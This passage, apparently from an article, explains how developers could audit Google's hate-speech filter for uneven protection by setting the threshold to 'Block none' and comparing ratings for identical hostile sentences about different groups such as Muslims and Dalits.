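Developers can test whether the filter rates hostility toward different groups differently, which outsiders can't easily do with YouTube's moderation. With the threshold at "Block none", Firebase developers can receive Google's ratings without blocking anything. ("Off" returns no ratings.) A developer could submit the same hostile sentence about Muslims, Dalits, veterans and undocumented immigrants, and compare the hate-speech ratings. Google's cloud platform also provides a numerical score, which would reveal smaller differences than the four rating levels.

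Testing one sentence wouldn't be enough to show that a filter protects one group less than another, since the filter may react to an unfamiliar word rather than to the group it refers to. But if hundreds of sentences about Dalits got lower hate-speech ratings than the same sentences about Muslims, the filter would be giving Dalits less protection, regardless of which groups Google's definition includes. Developers would have to repeat the test for each new model.
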